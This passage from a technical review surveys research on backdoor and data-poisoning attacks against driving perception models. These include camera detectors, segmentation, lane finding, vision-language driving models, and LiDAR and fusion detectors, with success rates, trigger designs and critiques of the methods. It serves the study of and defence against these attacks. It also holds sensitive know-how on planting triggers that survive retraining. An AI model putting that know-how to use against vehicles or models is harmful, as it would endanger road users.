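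Liu and colleagues designed another attack to get round these problems. They gave the trigger the colours and textures of the target class and placed it at random sizes and positions on a plain white background. With 1,300 such pictures, or 0.1% of ImageNet, all labelled "banana", the frozen-backbone detector drew the false box in 88.2% of cases. When they pasted the same trigger onto ordinary photographs for training, the rate was 20.4%.

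Texture alone doesn't explain the result. Liu and colleagues report that, with a larger backbone, the false box appeared 0.7% of the time for the clean version and 52.9% for the poisoned one. The trigger had to be fairly large. In the main experiment it was 80 pixels square, about 3.5% of the image, and at 40 pixels square the success rate fell to 42.1%.

This attack would be difficult to carry out through a web dataset. The attacker would need about 1,300 captions naming the chosen class on expired domains. All the pictures would also show the same pattern on a white background, so a developer who looks for altered copies of the same image, as Aubin and colleagues did, might remove most of them.

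### Retraining the backbone on clean data

The attack is most likely to work if the developer keeps the backbone frozen. Liu and colleagues also retrained the last one, two or three of the backbone's five stages on clean images for the detection task. After six passes through the data, the success rate of their purpose-built attack fell from 88.2% to below 20%. The detector also performed better on clean images, which gives developers a reason to retrain even if they don't suspect an attack. The first two stages always stayed frozen, because they mainly capture simple features and developers often leave them alone. The conclusion that full retraining removes the backdoor therefore goes slightly beyond what the experiment tested.

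Some backdoors survive fine-tuning of every layer, but only when the attacker prepares the weights for it. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers whose users fine-tune every layer on clean data. They cite an earlier attack whose success rate fell from 99% to 0% when users did this instead of freezing some layers. In their own method, the attacker collects images similar to the user's and optimises the trigger against several simulated fine-tuned models. The attacker then trains the backbone on the user's likely task and the backdoor together, and finally suppresses the backdoor so that it reappears only after the user fine-tunes the model.

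| Source | Attack | User's model | Retrained on clean data | Success after poisoning | Success after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | patch, 0.1% of images | detector | new parts only | 81.8% | 0.01% |
| Liu and colleagues | blended picture, 10% of images | detector | new parts only | 99.99% | 9.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | textured trigger, 0.1% of images | detector | new parts only | 100% | 88.2% |
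| Liu and colleagues | textured trigger, 0.1% of images | detector | new parts and one to three backbone stages | 100% | below 20% |
| Jin and colleagues | FAB, an earlier attack on the weights | classifier | everything | 97.3% | 22.4% |
| Jin and colleagues | *Poison-then-Hide*, on the weights | classifier | everything | 99.5% | 87.1% |

The classifiers in the last two rows sort aerial photographs into 45 kinds of scene. Jin and colleagues also tested the attack when the user's aerial photographs came from a different dataset than the attacker's. They counted a success only when the trigger changed the classifier's answer to the one the attacker wanted. By this stricter measure, the attack worked on 87.5% of images with a ResNet-50 backbone, 48.9% with CLIP and 39.7% with DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. When the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers and the user fine-tuned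 on handwritten digits, the rate was 0.04%. The attacker therefore has to guess the user's task quite closely.

Jin and colleagues found that the backdoor survived better when the poisoned backbone had also learned the user's normal task well. They suggest that the backdoor then relies on the same features as the task, which makes it harder to erase by fine-tuning. Someone who plants web images could train the backbone on road scenes alongside the trigger only by supplying many road scenes.

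Lighter retraining removes less of a backdoor. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) reports that an attack on a CLIP model, of the kind that processes images for vision-language models, still succeeded 94.17% of the time on average after three passes through 30,000 clean Flickr images. Those images were general web photographs, so the result is weak evidence about months of retraining on road scenes. But developers with little computing power may do only light retraining, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues expect such users to retrain only the last few layers.

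### Which parts of a robot model change

Zhou and colleagues measured how much each part of a robot model changes when a user fine-tunes it on clean demonstrations. The vision backbone and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements. They then planted backdoors in different parts of OpenVLA and fine-tuned the models on clean data. Afterwards, the average attack success rate on simulated tasks was 95.3% for a backdoor in the stable parts, 42.2% for one spread over the whole model, 10.8% for one in the parts that change most, and 7.8% for a simple patch backdoor.

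In these experiments, attack success means how much the trigger lowers the robot's task completion rate compared with a clean model. Any kind of failure counts, so the rates are weak evidence of whether the attacker could make the robot perform a chosen movement. Zhou and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, using everyday objects such as a blue mug as triggers, and measured an attack success rate of 79.8%. That figure is less certain than the simulated ones because the clean model completed only 29.3% of its tasks even without the trigger.

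The stability of the vision backbone helps an attacker who poisons web images, because those images affect that part of the model. But Zhou and colleagues planted their backdoor with robot demonstrations that paired the trigger with harmful movements, and ordinary web images contain no robot movements. A backdoor from web images could only change how the backbone represents the scene, and the unpoisoned parts of the model that control movement would then respond in a way the attacker hadn't trained.

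### Hiding an object might be easier than inventing one

Attackers might want a detector to miss an object, mislabel it or detect one that isn't there. Liu and colleagues tested only the last of these, although Abbasi and colleagues list hiding objects among the established aims of attacks on detectors.

There is reason to expect a trigger that hides objects to transfer better than one that creates false ones. A trigger can make the detector report a nonexistent car only if the backbone's features for the trigger match what the detector has learned about cars. Hiding a pedestrian only requires the features to become unlike a pedestrian's, or enough like road or wall for the detector to treat the region as background. Many different changes would do that, and the attacker would not need to know the detector's list of classes.

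The traffic-sign experiment in *BadNets* is slight evidence that a backdoor can survive retraining. After Gu and colleagues retrained their detector on Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered accuracy, but it no longer caused a specific error chosen by the attacker.

However, a sticker covers only part of a pedestrian or truck, and the detector can still use the rest. None of the transfer experiments described here tested whether a poisoned backbone makes a driving detector miss marked objects.

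### From ImageNet to road scenes

A second test by Liu and colleagues comes closest to covering the whole route. They trained two backbones on poisoned ImageNet images with "car" as the target. They then used the backbones in SMOKE and ImVoxelNet, two detectors that estimate objects' 3D positions from camera images, and trained the detectors on KITTI, a dataset of road scenes recorded from a car. The trigger produced a false car 11.9% of the time with SMOKE and 10.4% with ImVoxelNet, and never with the clean versions.

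The poisoned detectors were also worse on clean images. For the easiest objects, average precision, the usual score for detectors, fell from 15.6 to 12.9 for SMOKE and from 24.1 to 19.1 for ImVoxelNet. A developer comparing several backbones might have rejected the poisoned ones for that reason alone. Liu and colleagues show the trigger on walls and road signs in their pictures, but they don't report a test with a moving vehicle, so it is unclear whether the vehicle would detect a false car for long enough to brake.

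In that experiment the researchers poisoned a labelled dataset themselves. No published experiment seems to start with images scraped from addresses an outsider controls and end with a driving detector that responds to a trigger. Carlini and colleagues covered the steps from purchasable domains to a trained CLIP model, but used no trigger. Carlini and Terzis planted a triggered backdoor, but did not use the model in a driving detector. These results suggest that the whole route is possible, but multiplying their success rates would not give its chance of working, because each experiment used a different attack and model.

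## Backdoors in camera models for detection, segmentation and lane finding

Most attacks through a web-trained backbone failed because the backdoor did not carry over from one task to another. An attacker who poisons a driving model's own training data avoids this problem, since the false examples train the detector directly. But the attacker has to gain access to a smaller dataset, whose labels people or programs have often checked. Experiments on camera models assume very different amounts of access, from changing some labels to running the whole training process.

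### Four ways to corrupt a list of objects

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and a street scene may contain dozens of objects. A backdoor can therefore change a box's class or remove the box, for one object or for all of them. The trigger may be on the object it affects, like the sticker on the stop sign, or elsewhere in the picture.

BadDet, a 2022 paper by Chan and colleagues, defined four aims that researchers still use:

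- Object generation makes the detector report an object that isn't there.
- Region misclassification gives the object at the trigger a class that the attacker has chosen.
- Global misclassification gives that class to every object in the picture.
- Object disappearance removes an object from the list.

Abbasi and colleagues add a further possibility, which is to move a box away from the object it belongs to.

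A missed pedestrian is probably the most dangerous of these errors for a vehicle, because the planning software has nothing to avoid. It also seems to be the hardest to teach, because the model must learn to treat a region that still looks like a person or a car as background, whereas a false label gives it a specific output to associate with the trigger.

### Deleting boxes is often not enough

The usual way to train a detector to miss objects is to put a trigger on some objects in the training images and delete their bounding boxes. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The trigger was a blue square about a tenth as long as the object's shorter side and at most 24 pixels wide. Among the poisoned detectors, FCOS missed 35.1% of the triggered objects, Faster R-CNN missed 39.7%, and DINO, which is unrelated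 to the DINOv3 backbone, missed 97.4%.

In tests on traffic signs, raising the poisoning rate either left the attack's success rate low or badly damaged the detector's performance on clean images. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to plant a backdoor in a detector.

Their results for DINO are an exception to that conclusion. One possible reason is that FCOS and Faster R-CNN produce many overlapping boxes for each object, and the attacker has to suppress all of them. DINO is in the same family as DETR, which pairs each object with exactly one prediction during training, so deleting the object's box may give it a clearer training signal. Dunnett and colleagues leave the differences between detectors for further study.

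The BadDet+ attack also changes the training procedure, adding a penalty that rises steeply when the detector is confident about the true class of a triggered object. With this penalty, all three detectors missed between 97.0% and 98.5% of triggered objects in COCO. Average precision on clean images fell by about one point for FCOS and Faster R-CNN, and from 50.4 to 44.4 for DINO, a loss that a careful developer would probably notice.

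BadDet+ is poor evidence of what an outsider could do, because its attacker poisons 50% of the images, which would be up to 59,000 in COCO, and also rewrites the training objective. Dunnett and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that developers often pay other firms to train their models or start from weights made by others. Someone who can only contribute images is limited to the weaker method of deleting boxes, which still requires control of the labels.

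### How to count a vanished object

Papers on disappearance attacks have often reported the fall in mean average precision, the usual detector score averaged over all classes, when every object carries a trigger. That score can fall even when the detector still finds every object. If a detector draws a correct box around each object and a more confident false box next to it, half of its boxes are wrong and its average precision falls to about 50%. Dunnett and colleagues found that one published disappearance attack often produced such duplicate and phantom boxes.

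They instead count objects, putting the trigger on one at a time and recording a success if the detector no longer reports that object under its original class. A box matches an object if the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover.

This measure would also count a car as vanished if the detector had only relabelled it as a bus. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of a trigger based on a household object, uses a stricter rule for one of its disappearance attacks. The attack succeeds on an image only if no box of any class matches any object of the class the attacker wants to hide. The paper's rule for relabelling is looser. An image counts as a success if at least one object takes the attacker's class, so changing one car among ten scores the same as changing all ten.

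The success of relabelling attacks is hard to measure because a detector can give one object two boxes with different classes. On COCO, the original BadDet attack made detectors report the attacker's class for more than 99% of triggered objects, but they also reported the correct class for 45% to 76% of those objects. If a vehicle's detector reported both classes, the vehicle's response would depend on how later software chose between them.

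A good measure of disappearance would take the objects that an unpoisoned detector finds when the trigger is present and count how many the poisoned detector misses. An object would count as missed only if no box of any class remained on it, and the tests would cover different trigger sizes and positions. For vehicles, the measure should also record how long the object stays missing, because object-tracking software may bridge a gap of a few frames. Dunnett and colleagues count each object separately and test several positions, but don't subtract the objects that an unpoisoned detector would have missed anyway.

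### A pedestrian under an umbrella

*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs much less access. The attacker changes only labels, as a dishonest outside annotator could, and not the images or the training process. The trigger is a spatial relation between two objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead. COCO already contains photographs of this scene, and a vehicle fleet might also record it by chance.

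Zhao and colleagues counted an image as showing the relation if the top edge of the person's box lay between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box and the person's left and right edges lay within the umbrella's width. Of COCO's 118,287 training images, 1,779 (1.5%) met this definition. For one attack, they relabelled the person as a stop sign, and for another they deleted the person's box. They then fine-tuned two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, for 10 and 15 passes through the data.

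The test videos, filmed with a phone, showed real people with real umbrellas. In six videos with different lighting, angles and distances, YOLOv3 missed the person in an average of 99.7% of frames and YOLOv8 in 98.8%. In three more videos, in which the umbrella moved and people and umbrellas changed, the averages were 95.4% and 95.9%. Average precision on clean COCO images fell by less than one point.

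These results seem to contradict the finding that poisoned data alone is unreliable. Much of the difference may come from the trigger, because an umbrella is far larger than a 24-pixel square and appears in the training photographs as a real object under natural conditions. Zhao and colleagues also hid only people and umbrellas, while Dunnett and colleagues tried to hide objects of any class.

The videos are also limited evidence. The nine videos total less than five minutes, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the thousands of frames show only a handful of independent scenes. An umbrella can hide part of a person, which may account for some missed detections, and the researchers don't report how often a clean detector missed the person in the same frames. Occlusion can't explain the relabelling attack, though, in which the detectors reported a stop sign in more than 96% of frames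 on average. The camera was fixed, and the greatest distance was 17 metres, which is less than a car needs to stop at ordinary city speeds.

The trigger would also be hard to control. When the umbrella did not meet the trigger definition, the detectors still misbehaved in 0.5% to 3.9% of frames on average, and in 11% of frames in the worst video. More importantly, anyone carrying an umbrella in the rain could activate the backdoor. If such scenes are as common in the 5,000 COCO validation images as in the training set, only about 75 images would reveal it, so the overall score would hardly change. A developer who tested the detector separately on rainy streets would be much more likely to find the backdoor.

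An attacker who can't add images depends on how often the chosen scene already occurs in the dataset. In tests on one video, Zhao and colleagues found that the relabelling attack's success rate rose with the poisoning rate and levelled off above 0.9%, or about 1,065 images. They varied the number of poisoned images in a dataset of fixed size, so the threshold could be a number of images or a share of the dataset. Either way, the attacker would have to falsify more than a thousand annotations without a reviewer noticing that people under umbrellas had no bounding boxes.

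### Triggers at new sizes and positions

A trigger on a real street appears in a different part of the picture each time and grows as the vehicle approaches. Liu, Qiao and colleagues measured how much this matters for DETOUR. They trained a DETR detector with a small patch always in the top-left corner, then tested the patch at 144 positions across the image. The attack's average success rate was only about 4%.

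The attack's success also depended on the size of the patch in the image. After training with a patch 50 pixels wide, the attack succeeded 87% of the time at that size and about 70% at 100 pixels, but less than 10% at 10 pixels. An object that appears 50 pixels wide at ten metres appears 10 pixels wide at fifty metres, so this backdoor would probably not activate until the vehicle was close to the patch.

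To address this, the researchers varied the trigger during training by inserting photographs of a mug, taken from many angles, at random sizes and positions. With a mug 50 pixels wide in images 640 pixels wide, the average success rate over all positions was 91.4%, compared with 20.5% for a fixed patch. The attack made detectors report nonexistent objects in at least 96.9% of cases, miss real ones in at least 90.6%, and mislabel them in 79.1% to 82.6%.

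Without an attack, the detector's mean average precision on clean images was 72.2 at the 50% overlap threshold. Attacks lowered it by 0.1 to 7.8 points, depending on the attacker's aim. The loss was largest when the aim was to make the detector report nonexistent objects of random classes.

The mug attack required poisoning 30% of the training images for relabelling and 70% for disappearance, or about 35,000 and 83,000 images in COCO. Liu, Qiao and colleagues assume a malicious model provider who controls the data and the training, so the result is weak evidence about poisoning scraped or crowd-sourced data. They also inserted every mug digitally, and the success rates don't include the effects of a real camera, poor light or an object partly out of view.

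### How much real triggers lose

Dunnett and colleagues compare digital and physical triggers most directly. They trained four detectors on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset with a digitally inserted blue square, then tested them on new images with the same kind of digital trigger and on photographs of signs with a physical one. Judging by their sample sizes, the dataset had about 2,500 training images, of which BadDet+ would poison about half. The table gives the percentage of signs that vanished, averaged over three fixed arrangements of the trigger.

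| Detector | BadDet+, inserted trigger | BadDet+, real trigger | Boxes deleted, inserted trigger | Boxes deleted, real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.8% | 59.6% | 59.0% | 14.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.9% | 62.0% | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| DINO | 97.8% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 70.3% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.0% | 65.6% | 65.1% | 35.5% |

With real triggers, attack success fell by 13 to 34 percentage points for BadDet+, and by up to 45 points when the attacker only deleted boxes. The 0.5% of real signs missed by Faster R-CNN partly addresses the concern about ordinary misses. The backdoor in that detector had failed, and a clean detector would probably not miss many more signs, so the 62.0% for BadDet+ must be almost entirely due to the attack.

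Relabelling attacks lost less effectiveness with the real trigger, by the usual measure. BadDet+ made the detectors report the attacker's class for 68% to 90% of the real signs, compared with 92% to 98% of the digital ones. But the detectors still reported the correct class for 19% to 44% of the real signs, compared with 2% to 8% of the digital ones. With the original BadDet attack, Faster R-CNN reported the attacker's class for 94% of the real signs and the correct class for 99%.

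The size of the gap seems to depend on how the attacker made the training images. Zhao and colleagues trained on photographs that already contained real umbrellas, and their attack worked almost perfectly on video. Dunnett and colleagues trained on images with pasted squares, and their attack was much less effective with real squares. According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier researchers who used a T-shirt as the trigger took many real photographs for the same reason. An outsider who wants the backdoor to work on the road may therefore have to place a real object in many scenes, or find one that people already photograph often.

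### Segmentation: a sticker that turns cars into road

Vehicles can use a segmentation model's pixel labels to decide where they may drive. The model labels each pixel partly based on the pixels around it, so a trigger in one place can change the labels of pixels elsewhere.

Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, backdoored a model to label every car pixel as road when a Hello Kitty picture appeared on a wall, pavement or road. In the poisoned images, they changed only the labels of the car pixels and never put the picture on a car. This matches a plausible street attack, because someone can stick a picture on a wall but can't easily put one on every passing car.

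The attack worked less well the farther the trigger was from the car. Lan and colleagues tried placing the trigger next to the cars in the training images, so that the model would learn the connection more easily. They also tried giving random wrong labels to some other pixels in the poisoned images, on the theory that the model would rely more on the whole scene and respond to a distant trigger. The random labels leave visible errors, such as patches labeled as road in the middle of a tree, which an annotation reviewer might spot.

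Lan and colleagues tested three segmentation models on Cityscapes, a set of urban street scenes with 2,975 training images, and on a general photograph collection. On Cityscapes the trigger was 55 pixels square, or about 0.6% of the picture. Poisoning even 10% of the Cityscapes training set would take fewer than 300 images, but each one needs an altered label map. They assume a third-party supplier who can change both the pictures and the maps.

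The success rate for this attack is the share of car pixels that the model labels as road, which makes the danger hard to judge. A rate of 80% could mean that four cars in five disappear, or that a fifth of every car remains visible, in which case the planning software might still detect an obstacle and stop. Large, nearby cars also dominate the average because they cover the most pixels, so a small, distant car could vanish completely without changing the figure much. Counting the cars labeled entirely as road would be more informative.

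### Mud and cones on the lane

A lane-finding model outputs a row of points for each lane line and a flag that later software uses to check whether the line exists. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, trained such models to make three errors: losing all the lane lines, shifting them 60 pixels sideways, and rotating them by nine degrees. Losing the lines might make a driver-assistance system switch itself off, but a shifted line could steer the car out of its lane.

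Earlier attacks on lane detection laid conspicuous patches or mud textures directly over the image. Liao and colleagues instead used an image-generating model to add a small patch of mud or a traffic cone that fitted the scene. They poisoned 10% of the training images this way and changed the lane labels in them. That was about 8,800 images in CULane, a set of mostly urban scenes, and about 360 in TuSimple, a smaller set of motorway scenes.

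With mud as the trigger, the success rate averaged over the three errors was 66.5% to 76.4% on CULane, depending on the model. On TuSimple, where the tests covered only disappearance and the sideways shift, it was 80.7% to 95.4%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.8 to 3.1 points on CULane and by no more than 1.5 points on TuSimple.

The CULane figures look modest partly because the models make mistakes even on clean images. For the sideways shift, Liao and colleagues count the lane points that fall within 20 pixels of where the attacker wanted them. The poisoned version of LaneATT, one of the four models, put 74.2% of points in the right place on clean images and 74.2% in the attacker's place on triggered ones, so it was about as accurate at the attacker's task as at normal lane finding. The figures for lost lines may instead overstate the attack's effect, because they may include lines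 that an unpoisoned model would also have missed.

Liao and colleagues assume an attacker who has the training set and knows which model the developer will use, which helps to find the spot in each image where the trigger will have the most effect. When they put the mud at random places instead, the success rates on CULane fell by only 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points for the two models they tested. An attacker who didn't know the model would therefore succeed nearly as often. Being able to change thousands of images and their lane labels matters much more.

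For the road test, they placed two kinds of cone in four closed-road settings and took 100 photographs by day and night. The poisoned LaneATT model shifted the lanes as intended 57% of the time. This is only roughly comparable with the 74.2% in the digital test, because that figure is for mud and the road test used cones. When the researchers added artificial rain, blur or occlusion to the photographs, the rate fell to between 45% and 49%. The largest drop removed about a fifth of the successes, though the researchers call the drops slight.

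The test used still photographs, so it doesn't show whether a moving car would receive shifted lanes for long enough to leave its lane. Liao and colleagues also don't report how far the same cones shifted the lanes predicted by an unpoisoned model, which matters because a cone can hide part of a line. The result does show that a backdoor trained only on generated images of the trigger can respond to the real object more than half the time.

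### Driving models that answer in words

Some experimental driving systems ask a vision-language model what the car should do and pass its answer to ordinary planning software. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, planted backdoors in two such models. The triggers were everyday objects (a traffic cone, a football, a balloon, a rose and a fire hydrant), which made the models advise either sudden braking or sudden acceleration.

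Ni and colleagues used an image-editing model to add the object to road scenes and a language model to rewrite the driving advice to match. They trained the driving model on each altered scene together with the original scene and its normal answer, so that it would learn to change its advice only when the object was present. When a pedestrian held a red balloon, the model advised sudden acceleration 92% of the time. The researchers report a false attack rate of 0.3% on real-world data.

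Ni and colleagues assume the attacker is a company that supplies the finished model and controls its training. Someone who only contributed data would have to supply both the picture and the false answer. The closest evidence for this is the small patch in *BackdoorVLM*, which worked on general-purpose models with 1,000 poisoned examples but not with 200. A balloon is larger and more distinctive than the patch, so it might need fewer examples, but Ni and colleagues did not test this.

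*Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses reflections rather than an object as the trigger, and these could pass for an ordinary optical effect.

In these systems the backdoor produces a sentence of advice, and the planning software decides what to do with it. A planner that checked for obstacles independently could reject advice to accelerate towards a pedestrian, so the rate of dangerous driving could be much lower than the 92% rate of bad advice.

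## Backdoors in LiDAR and sensor-fusion models

A LiDAR sensor sweeps laser pulses across its surroundings and records a point wherever a pulse reflects off a surface. Each point has three coordinates and an intensity, which is the strength of the reflected light. One sweep of a street, called a frame, contains roughly 100,000 points. A detector turns this point cloud into three-dimensional boxes that give each object's position, size and heading.

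LiDAR points carry no colour, so a sticker that works as a trigger for a camera model may be almost invisible to a LiDAR. An attacker can add an object, which changes where the pulses reflect, or change a material, which changes how strongly they reflect. *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (2021) showed that extra points could plant a backdoor in a model that classifies single, isolated objects, and that success depended mostly on where the points were.

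A year later, *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) presented the first such attack on a LiDAR detector for whole street scenes. The attacker is one of several data suppliers, such as a car owner who uploads recordings and also draws the bounding boxes. The goal is to make the detector miss a car that has a certain object on it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report success rates above 90% on a public dataset, while accuracy on clean data fell by less than 10%, and high success with a real sensor. They assume the attacker knows the design of the victim's model. The triggers had to be large to collect enough LiDAR points. According to *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), one was a cargo bag 1.1 metres long and another an exercise ball 80 centimetres across, both on the car's roof.

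### Points that no sensor would return

Many experiments add the trigger's points to recorded frames by computer, which can produce data that no sensor would. A real object blocks pulses from reaching whatever is behind it, so a real trigger removes some points as well as adding others. An object also returns fewer points the farther away it is, with about a quarter as many at 40 metres as at 20 metres.

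The trigger in *Mirage* does not account for either effect. It starts as a ball of points two metres across, which Parsons and Li place on a pedestrian or cyclist. They leave the recorded points in place, add the trigger's 250 points and then make slightly shifted copies, so the detector receives 1,000 extra points.

One attack on PointPillars, a standard LiDAR detector, kept every label correct and put the trigger on one car in each of 16 frames, out of 3,260 training frames from KITTI. The already trained detector then went through this data about 40 more times. When the trigger was tested on 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists, the detector missed 99% of them and reported a car nearby in 73% of cases.

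It is doubtful how much of this result comes from the 16 poisoned frames. In a control run, Parsons and Li used a ball of random points as the trigger in both training and testing. The detector missed every pedestrian and cyclist, and reported a car in 42% of cases. A thousand extra points might hide a pedestrian from any detector, and the share of missed people changed little when Parsons and Li varied the poisoning rate. The optimised trigger did produce more false cars, but they had optimised it to make another, unpoisoned detector report cars, so it might also fool an unpoisoned PointPillars. They do not report testing this.

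The 73% also includes cars that the detector reported with a confidence as low as 0.1 and up to three metres from the trigger. The attack on a second detector, SECOND, used a larger trigger, 326 poisoned frames and an allowed distance of five metres. The random ball produced more false cars there than the optimised trigger, 56.5% against 47.5%. With a minimum confidence of 0.5, the optimised trigger did better, but its rate was only 25.5%, against 8.0% for the random ball.

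Parsons and Li also sketch a device that someone could build, a frame of small reflectors about 40 centimetres across that fits on a bicycle rack and is meant to keep the model from detecting the cyclist. In their simulations, triggers less than about two metres across seldom made the model classify people as cars, so the device is not a physical version of the trigger behind the 73%.

### A painted plate on a rear window

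In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) tried to make the simulated trigger match a real one. Polished metal reflects most of a laser pulse in one direction, so the sensor gets a strong return only when it faces the surface almost squarely. A rough, pale surface scatters the light and returns some of it at most angles. So they coated a metal plate of about 20 by 30 centimetres with titanium dioxide, a white pigment common in paint. They disguised the plate as a "Baby on Board" sign and put it on a car's rear window, where it stands out because glass returns few points.

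They then calculated how bright the plate would look to the sensor. The usual formula for rough surfaces needs the angles of the incoming and outgoing light, which an attacker can't know in advance, so they averaged over all angles and obtained

R ≈ (ρ/π)(A + 4B/(3π)).

Here ρ is the share of light that the surface scatters, and A and B depend on its roughness. With the study's values, the formula gives about 0.26 for titanium dioxide and 0.20 for paper. To reproduce the effect of distance, the simulation divides the number of points across the plate's width and height by the distance to the car, down to a set minimum.

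*MOBA* poisons 15% of KITTI's 3,712 training frames, or about 557, and falsifies their labels. In the main experiment, the false label is a box too small for the car. The researchers tested the trained detectors on about 500 new samples, recorded with a synchronised camera and LiDAR, with the plate on a car at various distances and angles. The attack success rate was 93.9% for VoxelNet, 94.0% for SECOND and 90.2% for PointPillars, which all use only LiDAR, and 95.9% for MVX-Net, which also uses a camera. The paper's main result, 93.5%, is the average of the four.

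The researchers report average precision of about 90% on clean data, but they don't report how an unpoisoned detector scores on the same data or responds to the plate.

The success rates seem to come from far fewer than 500 cases. All the rates for MVX-Net in the main comparison match whole numbers out of 49, such as 47 of 49 for the 95.9%. The rates for views from the left, straight ahead and the right match 11 of 12, 8 of 9 and 27 of 28, which add up to the VoxelNet result of 46 of 49. If the test did use 49 cases, the true rate for VoxelNet could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 98%. It is unclear how much a box had to shrink to count as a success. A shrunken box is also less dangerous than a missing one. When the researchers deleted boxes instead of shrinking them, VoxelNet missed the car 95.3% of the time.

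*MOBA* reports much higher success rates than earlier physical attacks. On the three LiDAR-only detectors, the method of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues succeeded 34% to 43% of the time, and BadLiDet, a 2023 attack, 40% to 50%. But Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues replaced the triggers in both attacks with their own plate, so the comparison suggests that realistic simulation helps with a small, flat trigger. It doesn't show how well a roof bag or a ball would have worked.

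Tests with other materials support the claim that reflection matters, but they fit the theory only loosely. A copper version of the sign worked 78.4% of the time, three paper imitations 46% to 51%, and an aluminium version 37.3%, although the formula used to choose the material had ranked aluminium second and paper last. Random brightness values in the simulated points worked almost as well as calculated ones (91.8% against 95.9%, a difference of two cases if there were 49), while a fixed brightness worked 79.6% of the time. Training on a range of brightness values may therefore matter more than calculating the right one.

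### How a fusion model combines two sensors

A fusion model combines camera and LiDAR data before it locates objects. MVX-Net projects each LiDAR point onto the camera image and attaches the image features at that spot to the point. Focals Conv-F does this only for the points it scores as important. Both detectors use image features only where a LiDAR point lands, so most of the image goes unused.

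This weakens an ordinary image trigger, because only a few of a small sticker's pixels coincide with LiDAR points, and they are different pixels in each frame. If the sticker has a colourful pattern, the detector receives different colours each time and has no constant signal to learn. Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues therefore used a patch of one solid colour and placed it where the car returned the most LiDAR points. They changed only the images and labels, not the LiDAR data.

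They compared this attack with three image attacks, BadDet, OptimizedTrigger and UntarOD. Each attack poisoned 15% of the KITTI training frames with a 15-by-15-pixel patch, again to make the detector shrink the boxes it draws around cars. The table gives the attack success rate, followed in brackets by average precision on clean data.

| Fusion model | Unpoisoned | OptimizedTrigger | BadDet | UntarOD | *BadFusion* |
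|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | (93.8) | 49.5% (18.9) | 39.3% (36.1) | 46.7% (65.0) | 95.3% (88.7) |
| Focals Conv-F | (94.8) | 5.5% (94.7) | 6.9% (96.4) | 7.9% (93.8) | 90.5% (95.1) |
| EPNet | (94.4) | 95.5% (95.4) | 5.9% (94.5) | 92.0% (95.3) | 92.4% (95.7) |

Focals Conv-F resisted all three ordinary triggers. The same attacks badly damaged MVX-Net's performance on clean data, so no developer would have accepted those models, and their success rates of 39% to 50% are weak evidence of a backdoor. Two of the three triggers worked more than 90% of the time on EPNet, which draws on continuous image features instead of scattered samples. The fusion design therefore greatly affected how well ordinary triggers worked, but it made almost no difference to an attacker who had taken it into account.

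However, small changes to the solid-colour trigger made the attack much less effective. On MVX-Net, adding a few pixels of other colours, as on a printed decal, lowered the success rate from 95.3% to 79.5%. A larger patch of 20 by 20 pixels lowered it to 62.4%. The researchers inserted all the patches digitally, so the effects of glare, dirt and a moving camera are unknown.

### Whether the clean sensor protects

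In the *BadFusion* experiment, the detector shrank the car's bounding box even though the LiDAR still recorded a full-sized car. *MOBA* tested the opposite case by poisoning only the LiDAR data, not the camera images, used to train MVX-Net. The box-shrinking attack worked about as well on MVX-Net as on the detectors without a camera.

The clean sensor may have helped more when the attack aimed to make cars disappear. *MOBA* made only 58.3% of cars vanish from MVX-Net's output, against 95.3% for VoxelNet, perhaps because the camera still showed a car. But the two detectors differ in other ways. MVX-Net's average precision on the triggered samples also fell by 99.8%, so the remaining boxes were probably of little use. *BadFusion*, which put the trigger only in the images, made 90% to 95% of cars vanish. Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues moved the boxes in the poisoned labels away from the cars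 because they considered deleting the boxes ineffective.

These results fit how fusion models learn. Developers train a model on the combined sensor data with a single set of labels, and the training does not require it to check one sensor against the other. If a trigger in one sensor's data always appears with a false label, the model can learn to follow the trigger even when the other sensor's data contradicts it.

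A vehicle could instead run a separate detector for each sensor and compare their results. If only the camera can register a patch, the LiDAR detector would have nothing to associate with the false labels and would probably still find the car. Neither study tested this arrangement. It would offer less protection against an object that both sensors can register, such as a painted plate, because the same false labels could plant a backdoor in both detectors. The vehicle would also need a rule for when the detectors disagree, and braking whenever either reports an obstacle would cause many false stops.

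Attacks on trained models are also a reason to be cautious about late comparison. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an attack that feeds a vehicle false LiDAR points chosen to agree with the camera image. Its inventors tested it on five fusion models, including one type that combines the sensors only when tracking objects. The attack doesn't involve poisoning, but it shows that an attacker can aim for agreement between sensors. None of the poisoning experiments included radar, so they don't show whether a third kind of sensor would help.

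### Sixteen frames or several hundred

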